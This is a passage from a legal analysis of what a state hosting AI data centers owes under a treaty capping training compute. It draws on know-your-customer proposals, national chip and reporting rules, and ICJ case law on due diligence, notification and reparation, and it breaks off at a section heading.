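*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that compute providers verify their customers' identities, as banks do. At the time, American cloud providers did not have to do this before renting out advanced AI computing.

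Under one proposal, the US government would set a threshold for the total number of operations a customer runs, and providers could calculate each customer's total from the chip-hours they already bill. Providers would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, look for fraud, keep records and report any customer that matched a government list of high-risk characteristics. The government could order them to refuse service to particular customers. It would review the threshold periodically with the industry, because developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation.

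Egan and Heim preferred this scheme to relying on export controls on chips alone because a government cannot recall a chip after it leaves the country, but a provider can cut off a remote customer at any time. They did not want a complete ban on Chinese customers, fearing it would drive them to build or rent computing power elsewhere. Customers could also go elsewhere if only one country adopted the scheme, so Egan and Heim recommended international cooperation as well.

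The US Commerce Department proposed rules along these lines in January 2024. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of all foreign customers and report when one trained a highly capable model. The reporting requirement came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which used a threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. The department had not finalized the rules by then and does not appear to have done so since, so a host state cannot count on American providers to file such reports.

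Even if the proposal had been in force, F's run would have been reported to the US government, not to State H. The proposal would not have covered the run if P was neither American nor a reseller for an American company.

The American chip rule of November 2026 may help State H more, although it serves a different purpose. Suppliers must obtain and keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, including their direct and indirect owners, according to National Law Review. If the data center does not give enough information, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. P may therefore already have a file on F that State H could obtain by asking for it. The file would probably identify F's owners and the computing power available to it, but the rule does not require P to record how many FLOP F uses to train a model.

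### What host governments require

Malaysia's permit rule of July 2025 covers only American chips that leave the country or pass through it, so it gives officials no record of those that arrive and stay. This helps explain why the government had no list of importers.

The government now plans to make data centers disclose how much electricity they use and how many AI chips they import. It expects to put a data center bill before Parliament in 2027. According to The Jakarta Post, Johari has said the disclosure duty will cover only chips subject to American export controls. That makes sense if the aim is to satisfy the US government, but it would leave a large gap in an agreement that limits FLOP, because a run on Chinese chips would count towards the limit too.

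The ministry also plans to collect information about customers continuously. None of its announced requirements would make a provider report the size of a training run.

Neither Singapore nor the United Arab Emirates is known to require providers to report the FLOP used in a customer's training run. Singapore amended its Cybersecurity Act in 2024 to supervise the security and resilience of major cloud and data center services. Its police have also arrested nine people in a chip smuggling case involving shipments suspected of reaching China through Malaysia, The Decoder reports. The United Arab Emirates promised the United States in 2025 to strengthen its protections against the diversion of American technology. Since November 2026, most advanced chips going there have needed an American licence, with an exception for certain approved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In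 The Cloud* (2026).

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must notify the European Commission within two weeks once training has passed 10^25 FLOP, or once the developer knows that it will. This duty applies wherever the developer is based and wherever it trains the model. F would have to notify the Commission of a model it trained in Malaysia and offered in France, but not of one it trained in Ireland and offered only in Asia. An EU member state could therefore host a training run ten times above the reporting threshold without receiving notice under the Act.

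### Does the provider's knowledge count as the state's?

P's engineers might watch F's training run every day for five weeks without anyone in State H's government knowing about it. The Articles on State Responsibility set out whose conduct counts as the state's, but contain no separate rule on whose knowledge counts as the state's. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice relied on what Albania's own coastguards must have seen. No international court appears to have attributed a private company's knowledge to its host government merely because the company operated in the country.

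The most sensible rule is that a state knows what its organs know, and what others learn while exercising public powers on its behalf. If State H's law authorised P to certify training runs, anything P's staff learned while certifying F's run could reasonably count as State H's knowledge, but not what P's sales department learned from F in ordinary conversation.

State ownership makes the case harder. Suppose State H's sovereign wealth fund appoints a serving ministry official to P's board, and the directors discuss F's training run at a meeting. State H could hardly claim that no official knew about the run, although company law might forbid the official to pass the information on. The claim would be much more plausible if the fund had appointed a retired banker.

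If everything P knew counted as State H's knowledge, State H would be responsible even when P and F worked together to deceive it, and its obligation to make an effort would become very close to an obligation of result. The argument for going that far is that a government that employs no inspectors and leaves all monitoring to P has chosen to rely on what P sees, so it seems unfair to let it disown P's knowledge when something goes wrong.

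It would be fairer to examine how State H supervised P. *From Compute to Coercion*, which outlines a legal framework for covert AI operations between states, takes this approach. Under its framework, states would meet their own duties by regulating private providers in proportion to the risk, for instance by requiring them to identify customers, keep records and report defined high-risk activities. It does not claim that the providers themselves have a general duty of due diligence under international law.

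A law that requires reports would change State H's position, because by passing it State H would have accepted that its officials need the information. Without such a law, P's records are evidence of what State H could have learned by asking, and State N must still persuade a court that a competent government would have asked.

If P breaks the law and files nothing, State H does not automatically know about the run. But a court could examine whether officials checked P's reports against other records. If P declared 5,000 chips while its building drew 60 megawatts, officials should have noticed the mismatch. Power records are well suited to this comparison, though they cannot show the exact number of chips.

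The timing of reports also affects what State H can know. If P had to report its customers' chip-hours every three months, officials might not learn about F's run until F had finished it and taken the model home. Monthly reports would give them at most six days before a 36-day run ended. If P had to report large bookings before giving customers access, officials would know about the lease from the start, but would still have to find out whether F planned one large run or many small ones.

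### Intermediaries and confidentiality

In the invented case, P owns the building and the chips and rents them directly to F. Real arrangements often involve more companies. In colocation, a landlord supplies the building, power and cooling, and a tenant installs its own chips. The tenant may rent the chips to a reseller, which may rent them to a developer. Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research, told The Star that colocation operators may have little idea who uses the computing power.

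If State H required only the building's operator to report, it might learn the name of a tenant and nothing about F. To learn about F, it would have to require each company in the chain to identify the next company it supplies with computing power. The American chip rule partly does this, since it covers indirect access through an intermediary and takes into account a customer's ultimate parent company.

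Public records can reveal who finances a company, but that does not establish who uses the company's chips or for what. Reuters, for example, found Singapore business filings showing that a subsidiary of Alibaba had provided financing to the Malaysian company Speedmatrix, The Business Times reports. Speedmatrix is linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of helping Chinese customers get access to restricted Nvidia chips. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China illegally. A Malaysian official could have found the same filings without Speedmatrix's help.

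Confidentiality agreements are another obstacle. Tan found it understandable that Malaysia's ministry lacked customer data, because most operators had signed such agreements and no rule had required them to disclose their clients. State H can largely solve this problem by legislation, because providers' standard terms generally allow them to disclose information when the law requires it.

The law could also require very little information. Officials could make the capacity calculation from the customer's name and ultimate owner, the number of chips and the dates of the lease, none of which would reveal F's code or data. Even so, a list of who is renting which clusters would be valuable to F's competitors, so Tan recommended a secure and confidential reporting system.

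### Reasons not to look

A host government may not want this information. Malaysia approved investments of 350.4 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026, including 123.5 billion for data center and cloud projects, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. A host government that questions customers closely may lose some of this kind of investment. Under a test of actual knowledge, it would also have a legal reason not to investigate P.

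On 12 November 2026, Johari said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centers. He was probably right about the law, and his response shows how a legal gap can keep officials from investigating. Less than two weeks later, after the new American rule appeared, he said verification was under way with the relevant agencies.

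The United States has given host governments a reason to check how their data centers are used. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of its chip rule, and it could respond by restricting imports or blacklisting companies. For an economy that depends on American chips, these penalties are probably a more immediate worry than a claim under international law. But the United States is concerned with who gets access to American chips, so a host government could satisfy it completely and still not know that a French or Indian firm was training a model above a treaty limit.

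## What must the host state do to prevent and report?

An effort clause requires State H's officials to act once they know, or should know, of a serious risk that F's run will exceed 10^26 FLOP. But a clause requiring "all necessary and appropriate measures" does not list those measures. A dispute about paper pulp produced one of the fullest judicial accounts of what a diligent government does.

### Two pulp mills on the River Uruguay

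The River Uruguay forms part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay. In 1975 the two countries agreed by treaty how to manage it and set up a joint river commission. A country that plans works likely to affect the water must inform the commission, which has 30 days to decide whether the plan might cause significant damage to the other country. If it might, the country planning the works must send the technical details to its neighbor, which has 180 days to respond. If the neighbor objects, the two countries have another 180 days to negotiate.

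In October 2003 Uruguay authorised a subsidiary of the Spanish company ENCE to build a pulp mill on its bank of the River Uruguay. In February 2005 it authorised the Finnish company Botnia to build another a few kilometres away. Argentina feared pollution and sued in May 2006. ENCE gave up its site that September, but Botnia's mill opened in November 2007. As with F's run, a foreign firm chose the activity, and another state complained about how the host government had handled it.

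The International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010) is the leading judgment on both prevention and reporting. The Court treated Uruguay's duties to inform and consult separately from its duties to prevent pollution.

The court found, by 13 votes to 1, that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform and consult. The river commission had asked several times for documents, but Uruguay sent only a public summary of ENCE's environmental study and nothing about Botnia's mill. Uruguay sent Argentina the full assessments only after issuing the permits, starting 18 days later for ENCE's mill and about six months later for Botnia's. It also authorised construction before the period for negotiation had ended.

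Uruguay argued that the companies' representatives had told the commission about the mills. The Court held that this could not replace notice from the state, because the treaty put the duty on the state. Uruguay also could not rely on its own permit rules, because a state may not use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. By the same reasoning, a message from P to an AI treaty's agency would not count as State H's report unless the treaty allowed it, and a law that kept P's contracts secret would not excuse State H's failure to report.

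The Court rejected Argentina's pollution claim by 11 votes to 3. It held that a precautionary approach did not shift the burden of proof from Argentina to Uruguay, although it expected Uruguay to help by providing any evidence it had. Both governments submitted a vast amount of scientific material, but it did not show that the mill's discharges had exceeded the limits or that the mill had caused an algal bloom in February 2009. Two of the dissenting judges, Al-Khasawneh and Simma, thought the Court could not weigh such material properly without appointing its own experts.

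Argentina could use the dates on permits and letters to prove that notice came late, but it needed chemical evidence to prove pollution. State N could likewise show fairly easily that State H had sent no report by the deadline. Showing that State H's inspectors had been careless would be harder, because State N would need to know what they could have learned about P's machines, and it might have to argue about chip-hours and power readings before judges with no technical training.

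A failure to report can therefore be a breach by itself. If the agreement required State H to report every planned run above the limit, State H would breach that duty by failing to report one, even if its police cut the power before F reached 10^26 FLOP. Reporting on time would not excuse State H if it then let the run continue.

### Rules, enforcement and assessment

Uruguay's duty to prevent pollution was an obligation of conduct. It had to adopt suitable rules, and the Court also expected "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement" and administrative control over public and private operators, such as monitoring.

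The Court also held that general international law requires a state to assess the environmental impact of a planned industrial activity if it may cause significant harm across a border. The state must do this before the project begins and monitor the effects once it is operating. International law does not specify what the assessment must contain, so each state decides that, considering the project's size and likely effects.

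That freedom would cause problems if governments applied the same rule to AI. One ministry might ask a developer only for the number of chips and the length of the lease, while another might demand months of safety tests, and both could claim to have made an assessment. An agreement would therefore need to list what an assessment must contain at a minimum, at least for training runs near the limit.

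Uruguay also had no duty to obtain Argentina's consent. Once the negotiations failed in February 2006, it could proceed with construction at its own risk. An AI agreement with a fixed limit would be stricter, because State H could not make a prohibited run lawful by consulting other governments first.

### The 2025 climate opinion

In July 2025 the Court explained the standard of diligence in more detail in an advisory opinion on climate change (United Nations, 2025). The General Assembly had asked what international law requires states to do about greenhouse gases. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but this one was unanimous, only the fifth in the Court's history by the count of the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

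The Court held that states must use all the means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate system. It called the standard of diligence stringent because the scientific evidence shows a grave threat to all states.

It then set out factors for judging a state's efforts. A state must take appropriate measures, including rules for private operators and effective enforcement. It must actively seek the scientific information it needs to judge the risk, and take account of relevant international standards, which may include non-binding ones. Scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible damage. The state must also assess risks and, where appropriate, notify and consult other states. Its duties depend partly on its capabilities.

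Some governments had argued that private companies' emissions were not the conduct of states. The Court replied in paragraph 428 that a state can be responsible for its own failure to regulate, for example if it has not taken the legislative measures necessary to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. This responsibility does not require attributing the companies' emissions to the state. Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States’ legal obligations* lists the duty to regulate private actors among the opinion's main findings.

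By the same reasoning, State N could complain that State H had no law on large training runs, or had one but nobody to enforce it. The Court added that a state may also commit a wrongful act by granting licences for fossil fuel exploration or subsidising fossil fuels. A subsidy to P's data center could likewise count as evidence against State H if officials kept paying it after they learned that the run was breaking the limit.

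### How much of this applies to AI?

Courts have used the reasoning in *Pulp Mills* beyond rivers. The seabed chamber relied on it in 2011 when it explained what a state must do to "ensure" that a mining company obeys the rules. If an AI agreement contained an effort clause, a court would very probably also ask whether State H had suitable rules, enforced them, and supervised P.

The stringent level of care is harder to transfer to AI training. On climate change, the Court could rely on decades of scientific assessments that governments had reviewed, and on a temperature goal that nearly all states had accepted. Researchers disagree much more about the danger of any particular AI model, and governments have not adopted a common limit.

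An agreement could help settle how much care a host state owes. The diligence required increases with the gravity of the possible harm, so if the parties declared that training runs above 10^26 FLOP might threaten human survival, a court would have strong reason to expect great care from them. If the preamble mentioned only "responsible innovation", State H could argue for a much lower standard.

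The two problems also differ in speed. An inspector who finds that a pulp mill is releasing too much phosphorus can order a repair, and the river may recover. Greenhouse gases build up over decades. P's cluster needs only about 36 days to reach the limit, so inspections every six months, which would be adequate for a factory, could miss the whole run.

Paragraph 428 explains how a state can breach a duty to regulate private companies, but the duty in that case came from climate treaties and the customary rule on environmental harm. The paragraph therefore does not fill the gap in customary law when there is no agreement.

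### When assessment and notice fall due

The International Court of Justice (2015) clarified the order of the steps in two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. A state must first find out whether its planned activity risks significant harm across the border, for example through a preliminary assessment. If it does, the state must carry out a full environmental impact assessment. If that confirms the risk, the state must notify the other state and consult it where this is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce the risk.

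Nicaragua had dredged part of the San Juan River, near the border. The Court found that the dredging did not create a risk of significant harm to Costa Rica, so general international law did not require Nicaragua to carry out a full assessment or notify Costa Rica.

Costa Rica had built a road about 160 kilometres long, roughly two thirds of it along the river. Given the project's scale and its closeness to the river and the wetlands downstream, the Court concluded that the risk required an assessment. It rejected Costa Rica's argument that an emergency justified building without one. Costa Rica also produced studies made after construction had begun, but these did not meet the requirement because they measured the effects of the stretches already built, not the risk of future harm, as ASIL explains. Costa Rica had therefore breached its duty to carry out an assessment, although the road's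 sediment made up at most 2% of the river's load.

Because Costa Rica had made no proper assessment, the Court could not determine whether Costa Rica should have notified Nicaragua. A government that never looks for a risk can thus avoid a finding that it failed to report one, though it still breaches the duty to assess. An AI agreement could close this gap by making the duty to report depend on a plain fact, such as a booking large enough to reach the limit.

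The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) set out a fuller procedure. Article 6 requires the host state's prior authorisation for any activity the Articles cover, and Article 7 requires the state to base its decision on an assessment. If the assessment indicates a risk of significant harm abroad, Article 8 requires the host state to give the state likely to be affected timely notice and the available technical information. The host state must then wait up to six months for a reply before deciding whether to authorise the activity.

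If the host state sends no notice, Article 11 allows another state with reasonable grounds for concern to request one, giving its reasons. During any consultations that follow, the host state must, if asked, arrange appropriate and feasible measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period. Under Article 14, the host state may withhold data vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, but it must cooperate in good faith to provide as much information as it can.

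These rules would suit State H in some respects. Article 14, for example, would let it report the size and date of F's run without handing over F's code. But only some of the rules restate customary law, and others, including the exact six-month period, are better seen as proposals.

The timetable also depends on someone asking for permission. Uruguay should have informed the river commission once a company had applied for an environmental permit and before the ministry granted it. If State H licenses only data centers, F needs no permit for a training run, so there may be no equivalent period between application and approval. P's building permit might be three years old, and the officials who granted it could not have known what F would do there.

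Even if State H licensed individual runs, a six-month wait would be about five times as long as F's run. Governments might accept that delay for a few exceptional projects. For lawful runs near the limit, an agency would need to answer in days, probably from a standard form.

### Why precise reporting duties usually need a treaty

Customary law includes some duties to warn. Albania, for example, should have warned the British ships about the mines in the Corfu Channel. But the danger there was immediate, and the ships were in sight. When a risk is more distant, custom is much less exact about whom a state must tell, how quickly, and in what detail.

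The Chernobyl accident made this gap clear. A reactor at the Soviet plant exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear power station had detected radiation that morning. Many governments thought the Soviet Union should have warned them, but no general treaty specified when it had to do so.

Five months after the explosion, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It covers accidents at private as well as government facilities. If radioactive material has crossed a border, or may do so, and could endanger safety in another country, the state must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that monitors nuclear activities. It must give the time, exact location and nature of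 the accident, and then supply further details, such as the likely cause and the weather. Each party must also name an authority and a contact point to send and receive these messages.

An AI agreement could borrow much of this form. State H might report the location of P's data center, the number of chips, the computation done so far and F's name. It should also report whether anyone has copied the partly trained model. But F's training run can be prohibited even if there has been no accident or sign of danger abroad, so the agreement would need a different trigger for the duty to notify.

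Nuclear safeguards include a reporting duty with a fixed deadline. Under the safeguards agreements that most non-nuclear-weapon states have with the IAEA, a government keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports changes in the stock, even when nothing has gone wrong. It normally has 30 days after the end of the month in which a change occurred. States had to negotiate this deadline because it could not be derived from a general duty to be careful.

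States and inspectors can disagree about when a declaration is due. Under an older rule, states had to give the IAEA design information about a new nuclear plant no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. In the 1990s the agency began asking for it as soon as a government decided to build. Iran accepted the newer rule in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was returning to the older one. When Iran disclosed its underground enrichment plant at Fordow in September 2009, it argued that the disclosure was still early because no nuclear material had arrived. The IAEA considered the disclosure late because, in its view, Iran could not return to the older rule on its own.

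Negotiators on AI would have to make a similar choice. Suppose F starts its run on 1 March and passes the limit around 5 April. If State H had 30 days after the end of each month to report, as states do for nuclear material, its report on March's computing could arrive as late as 30 April. F might have left with the finished model three weeks earlier. A duty to report large bookings before the customer gets access would give the other parties at least the 36 days of the run to respond.

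### When a state cannot control what happens on its territory

A government may be unable to do what it knows it should. The International Court of Justice considered this problem in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). The Democratic Republic of the Congo had sued Uganda for invading it, and Uganda counterclaimed that the Congo, then called Zaire, had for years tolerated rebels in its eastern mountains who attacked Uganda.

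The Court accepted that the rebels had operated freely near the border before May 1997. But the area was mountainous and far from the capital, Kinshasa, and the central government had almost no presence there. Neither Zaire nor Uganda had been able to stop the rebels. The Court therefore did not treat Zaire's inaction as toleration of the attacks.

Several judges disagreed. *Separate opinion of Judge Kooijmans* describes it as a partial failure of state authority when a government tolerates armed groups because it lacks the means to control them. Kooijmans thought that a state with a duty of vigilance should have to show what efforts it had made and what difficulties it had met. Judge Tomka wrote that neither difficult terrain nor the absence of central government removes the duty. In *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Kateka*, the judge Uganda had appointed for the case complained that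 the Congo's inability was a recurring theme in the judgment, whereas the Court held Uganda responsible for the exploitation of Congolese resources even though this was not Ugandan government policy.

The majority demanded more of Uganda in the Congolese district of Ituri, where Uganda had real power because its army occupied the district. The Court held that Uganda had to take appropriate measures against looting there, including looting by private persons.

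State H's position is closer to Uganda's in Ituri than to Zaire's in the mountains. Its police can reach P's building by road, and it could stop every chip inside with one order to the power company. State H also approved the data center, probably competed for it, and could have made proper supervision a condition of the permit, whereas Zaire had not invited the rebels to settle near its border.

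State H's main weakness is likely to be a lack of expertise. A ministry with three engineers may not understand half the reports it receives from fifty data centers. The climate opinion helps State H to some extent, because the Court accepted that states with fewer resources need not do as much as richer ones. But the Court also held that limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption from due diligence, and that the required care increases as a country develops.

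The International Law Commission (2001) took a similar view in its commentary on the Prevention Articles. It accepted that a state's economic level is relevant, but expected every government to have a minimum of vigilance, infrastructure and monitoring for hazardous activities on its territory. State H therefore might not need its own laboratory to detect training from power signals, but it would be hard to excuse a ministry that kept no list of large clusters or had nobody to read P's reports.

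It is less clear whether State H must refuse new data centers until it can supervise the ones it has. No existing judgment requires exactly this. Under an agreement to limit training, though, the argument for such a duty would be strong, because State H chooses how quickly the industry grows. If it approves fifty large clusters but can check only ten, it has helped create its own inability to supervise them, and it would be odd to let it use that inability as a defense against State N.

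Small states would object that this rule keeps computing, and the income from it, in rich countries that already have many engineers. The concern is serious, but supervision need not cost much compared with the industry. The chips in a cluster like P's may be worth about $2.5 billion, so an annual fee of 0.1% would raise $2.5 million, enough to pay 25 inspectors $100,000 each. Neighbouring countries could also share an inspectorate, or an international agency could lend staff.

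The nuclear system offers a partial model for lighter duties. States with very little nuclear material can agree with the IAEA to suspend many of the detailed safeguards procedures. Since 2005 the agency has not offered this arrangement to states that have or plan a nuclear facility. The exemption depends on how much there is to inspect, not on how poor the country is. A similar rule for AI would lighten the duties of states with no large cluster on their territory, but not those of State H.

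### From the licence to the warning

The table sets out what State H should do about F's run. The middle column applies without an AI agreement, but only if customary law already covers the harm the run risks or the right it threatens.

| Step | Support in existing law | What only an agreement would require |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the run:** pass a law | States must regulate private activities that threaten significant environmental harm abroad. | A ban on runs above 10^26 FLOP, with penalties |
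| License the activity | The Prevention Articles call for prior authorisation of physically hazardous activities. | Approval of each large run, or of each large booking |
| Check customers | General supervision of private operators, with no fixed list of questions | Records of owners, chips, lease dates and chip-hours |
| **On suspicion:** make inquiries | A state may have to explain what it has investigated. The UN's cyber norm expects an inquiry after a good-faith warning but is voluntary. | An inquiry and a reply within a fixed number of days |
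| Suspend the work | The Prevention Articles provide for suspension, where appropriate, during consultations. | Suspension when a run is likely to pass the limit, even without evidence of harm |
| **On confirmation:** stop the run | Reasonable steps to stop it if it endangers another state or violates its rights | A stop because of the run's size alone |
| Notify other states | A warning to states in known and immediate danger | A report to all parties, with set contents and a deadline |

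State H has to do some of this work years before F arrives. Its officials need legal power to demand P's records, enter the building and order P to disconnect a customer. Without that power, they might discover the run in its second week and then spend four weeks asking parliament to grant it. The licence for P's data center should also require P to impose the same duties on anyone who rents the chips and sublets them.

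Customer checks should take place before F gets access. When P reports the eight-week booking, a diligent official would see that F could exceed the limit, ask for a written statement of F's plans, and set a date for checking P's chip-hours against that statement.

Suppose F says it will do several small runs, but in the third week P's records suggest one continuous run across the whole cluster. That run would be about two weeks from the limit, so the ministry should question P and F immediately and give them a day or two to answer. Ordering P to preserve its records would also be sensible, because F could delete its own files when the lease ended.

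If the answers are evasive, State H can suspend the run without destroying F's work. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints, so that a hardware failure does not ruin weeks of training. F could restart from the latest checkpoint and lose perhaps a few hours of computation. A two-day suspension would still cost P or F around $5 million, since P's cluster earns about $2.6 million a day at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour.

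The harm to F is a good reason to require evidence before a suspension, but a court would probably find it modest compared with a risk that the parties had agreed to treat as grave. State H could reduce that harm by promising a quick decision and letting the run resume as soon as F proved the run was lawful. State H would be in a much weaker position if it kept the machines off for three months while two ministries argued over who was in charge.

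Once officials confirm that the run has passed the limit, or that F intends it to, they should order P to end it. They should also notify the other parties, especially State D, which has direct power over F. State H should send the notice itself, through the channel the agreement provides. Uruguay's experience suggests that informal contacts and already public material would be a poor substitute.

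The warning is urgent even if State H stops the run in time. F may already have copied a checkpoint with 9 × 10^25 FLOP of training to another country. The checkpoint would need only another 10^25 FLOP to reach the limit there, and a cluster with a tenth of P's chips could do that in about 36 days. The government hosting that cluster would have no reason to notice it from its size alone, unless State H had told it about the checkpoint.

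## What follows from a breach, and who can claim?

Suppose State H and State N are parties to an agreement with the effort clause. F finished its run, State H's officials did nothing, and State N can prove that they should have acted. The date of the breach matters because State N can demand more while F's chips are still running than after F has taken the model to its home country.

### When the breach starts and ends

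Under Article 14(3) of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state that must prevent an event breaches its duty when the event occurs, and the breach lasts as long as the event continues. If F starts on 1 March and uses the whole cluster for its eight-week lease, the run passes 10^26 FLOP around 5 April and ends on 26 April. State H is then in breach of the effort clause for about three weeks, even if its officials were already careless in early March. The model may exist for years afterwards, but the ILC's commentary distinguishes a continuing breach from a completed one whose effects last. State H's breach would therefore end with the run, unless the agreement also forbade keeping the model.

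State H can break other duties much earlier. If the agreement gave each party a year to pass a law against large runs and State H passed none, it would be in breach the day after the deadline, even if it had no large data center yet. If it had to report large bookings before the customer got access and did not, it would be in breach on 1 March, five weeks before the run passed the limit.

Harm and its causes become important when State N asks for reparation. *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation* (2026) cites the International Court of Justice's climate opinion, which explains that causation matters for reparation but not for responsibility in the abstract.

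### Stopping the run and deleting the model

While the breach continues, Article 30 obliges State H to end it, which it can do by ordering P to disconnect the machines. Article 30 also requires assurances or guarantees against repetition if the circumstances call for them. State N might ask for a new law on large bookings, or for international inspectors in P's building. The International Court of Justice is reluctant to order such guarantees. In the pulp mills case, it refused Argentina one because it saw no reason to suppose Uruguay would repeat conduct the Court had declared wrongful. State N would have a better chance if F's run were the third such run in State H.

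State H must also make full reparation for any injury its breach caused. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's Court, set this standard in 1928 in a dispute over a nitrate factory that Poland had taken at Chorzów. It held that reparation should undo the effects of the wrongful act as far as possible. Reparation can take the form of restitution (restoring the earlier situation), compensation, or satisfaction (such as an apology or a formal finding of breach).

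Restitution would most naturally mean deleting the model. If the model is still on P's machines, State H could order P to isolate it, preserve the logs as evidence and then erase it. F might reply that the agreement allowed training up to 10^26 FLOP, so it should keep the last checkpoint from before the limit. That is a reasonable reading of restitution, and it would leave F with most of what it wanted. Negotiators who want to prevent this would have to make the agreement require deleting everything that a prohibited run produces.

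Deletion also leaves copies elsewhere intact. Article 35 does not require restitution that is materially impossible, and State H has no legal power to erase a file in State D. State H could hand over P's records and ask State D to act, but State N would have to seek deletion from State D.

If nobody has suffered harm, State N will probably receive only a declaration. The Court considered its own finding of breach sufficient satisfaction for Uruguay's failures to inform and consult, and for Costa Rica's failure to assess the environmental impact of its road. State N might still recover some expenses. In 2018 the Court ordered Nicaragua to pay Costa Rica about $379,000 over its unlawful activities on Costa Rican territory, of which about $236,000 covered expenses, including monitoring flights and satellite images. State N could similarly claim the cost of tracing F's model, if it would not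 have spent the money otherwise.

### Would the harm have happened anyway?

In the earlier example, a criminal group uses F's model to attack State N's power grid. If the attack causes a blackout and $2 billion of damage, State N must prove "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between State H's failure and the blackout to recover that sum from State H. Albania had to compensate Britain after Corfu Channel, where a warning could have saved the ships, but Bosnia received no compensation from Serbia because it had not shown that Serbian efforts would have averted the genocide.

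State H's obvious argument is that F would have continued the training elsewhere. If officials had cut the power in the third week, F could have taken a checkpoint with about 6 × 10^25 FLOP of training to a similar cluster abroad and passed the limit there about two weeks later. The criminals might still have obtained much the same model.

The strength of this argument depends on where else F could have trained. Few providers are likely to have 36,000 advanced chips available at short notice. If all the available clusters were in states that had joined the agreement, State H would be arguing that another government would also have breached it, and a court should be reluctant to accept that. An available cluster in a state outside the agreement would make the argument much stronger. F's correspondence with other providers would be useful evidence, though State N may have trouble getting it.

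State H could also argue that a lawful model would have done the same damage. F could lawfully train with just under 10^26 FLOP, and its eight-week run reached about 1.6 × 10^26, so State N must show that the extra training made a difference. If F's checkpoints survive, experts could test whether the last lawful version could plan the same attack. If it could, State H's breach probably did not cause the blackout. Any fixed limit on training creates this problem, because a model just above the limit is seldom much more dangerous than one just below it.

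The criminals' own choice is a weaker defence for State H. According to Oyarzábal, the ILC's 2001 commentary on causation mentions directness, foreseeability and proximity, but also whether the harm fell within the purpose of the rule the state broke. If the parties limited training because they feared criminals would misuse large models, the blackout is the kind of harm they wanted to prevent. State N would still have to answer the other two arguments.

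### Lessons from the Congo war

The International Court of Justice (2022) applied the causation test to a state that had failed to control private armed groups during the second Congo war. In 2005, the Court had held Uganda responsible for invading the Congo and for failing to keep order in the occupied district of Ituri. The two governments could not agree on a payment, so the Court had to decide what Uganda owed.

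For Ituri, the Court reversed the burden of proof. Uganda owed reparation even for injuries that independent rebels had inflicted, unless it could show that its own failure had not caused a particular injury. Outside Ituri, the Congo bore the usual burden of proof. It received nothing there for the acts of rebel groups as such, because Uganda did not control the groups and had no duty to supervise them. Uganda could still be liable for supporting a group if that support was a sufficiently direct and certain cause of an injury.

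State N would probably have to prove causation. It would prefer the rule for Ituri, under which State H would have to prove that F would have finished the model anyway, and it could argue that State H has more power over P's building than Uganda had over Ituri. But the Court reversed the burden of proof there because Uganda was an occupying power, and it refused to let Uganda rely on the reasoning about Serbia because that case did not concern an occupation. State H governs its own territory lawfully, and under Corfu Channel, control of territory does not by itself shift the burden of proof.

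State N would have some help, because the International Court of Justice has accepted that the causal link required may vary with the rule broken, and that a judge can apply the burden of proof flexibly where the respondent is better placed to establish a fact. State H might have to explain what its inspectors could have done in March. But the Court will not presume that missing evidence would have supported the claimant, so State N could lose if F's records had disappeared.

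Proving the size of a loss is easier than proving its cause. The Court did not require the Congo to name every victim or describe every ruined building, and it accepted less proof at this stage than it had required to establish responsibility. In exceptional cases, if a wrongful act has clearly caused an injury whose extent is uncertain, the Court may award a global sum within the range the evidence suggests. State N would not need proof of loss from each household that lost power, but a global sum would not be available if the cause of the blackout were in doubt.

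The Congo ultimately claimed about $11.3 billion in compensation. Ventura's *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* records that the Court awarded $325 million, less than 3% of that, in five equal annual instalments, the last due on 1 September 2026. About half the claim was for damage to the Congolese economy as a whole. The Court rejected that part because the Congo had not shown a sufficient causal link. A government that blamed a prohibited model for unemployment or a financial panic would face the same difficulty. State N also could not ask for extra money to deter other hosts, because the Court treats reparation as compensation, not punishment.

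The International Law Commission (ILC) may clarify some of this. In 2025 it took up compensation as a topic and appointed Mārtiņš Paparinskis to lead the work (ILC, *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts*, 2025). When members debated his first report in July 2026, Oyarzábal disagreed with him about treating causation separately from the primary rules, and argued that compensation should be tailored to the obligation a state has broken. On that view, the parties to an AI agreement would do well to write their own test for causation. They could presume that a host state which ignored a specific warning had helped cause the training run, unless the host proves otherwise.

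Oyarzábal also supports Paparinskis's proposal for a safeguard against crippling compensation. Uganda had argued that a state should not have to pay more than it can afford, but the Court found the award within Uganda's means, so it did not need to decide whether such a limit applies. A limit could matter a great deal to a small host state, because a blackout across several countries might cost more than its annual budget.

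### Which states may claim

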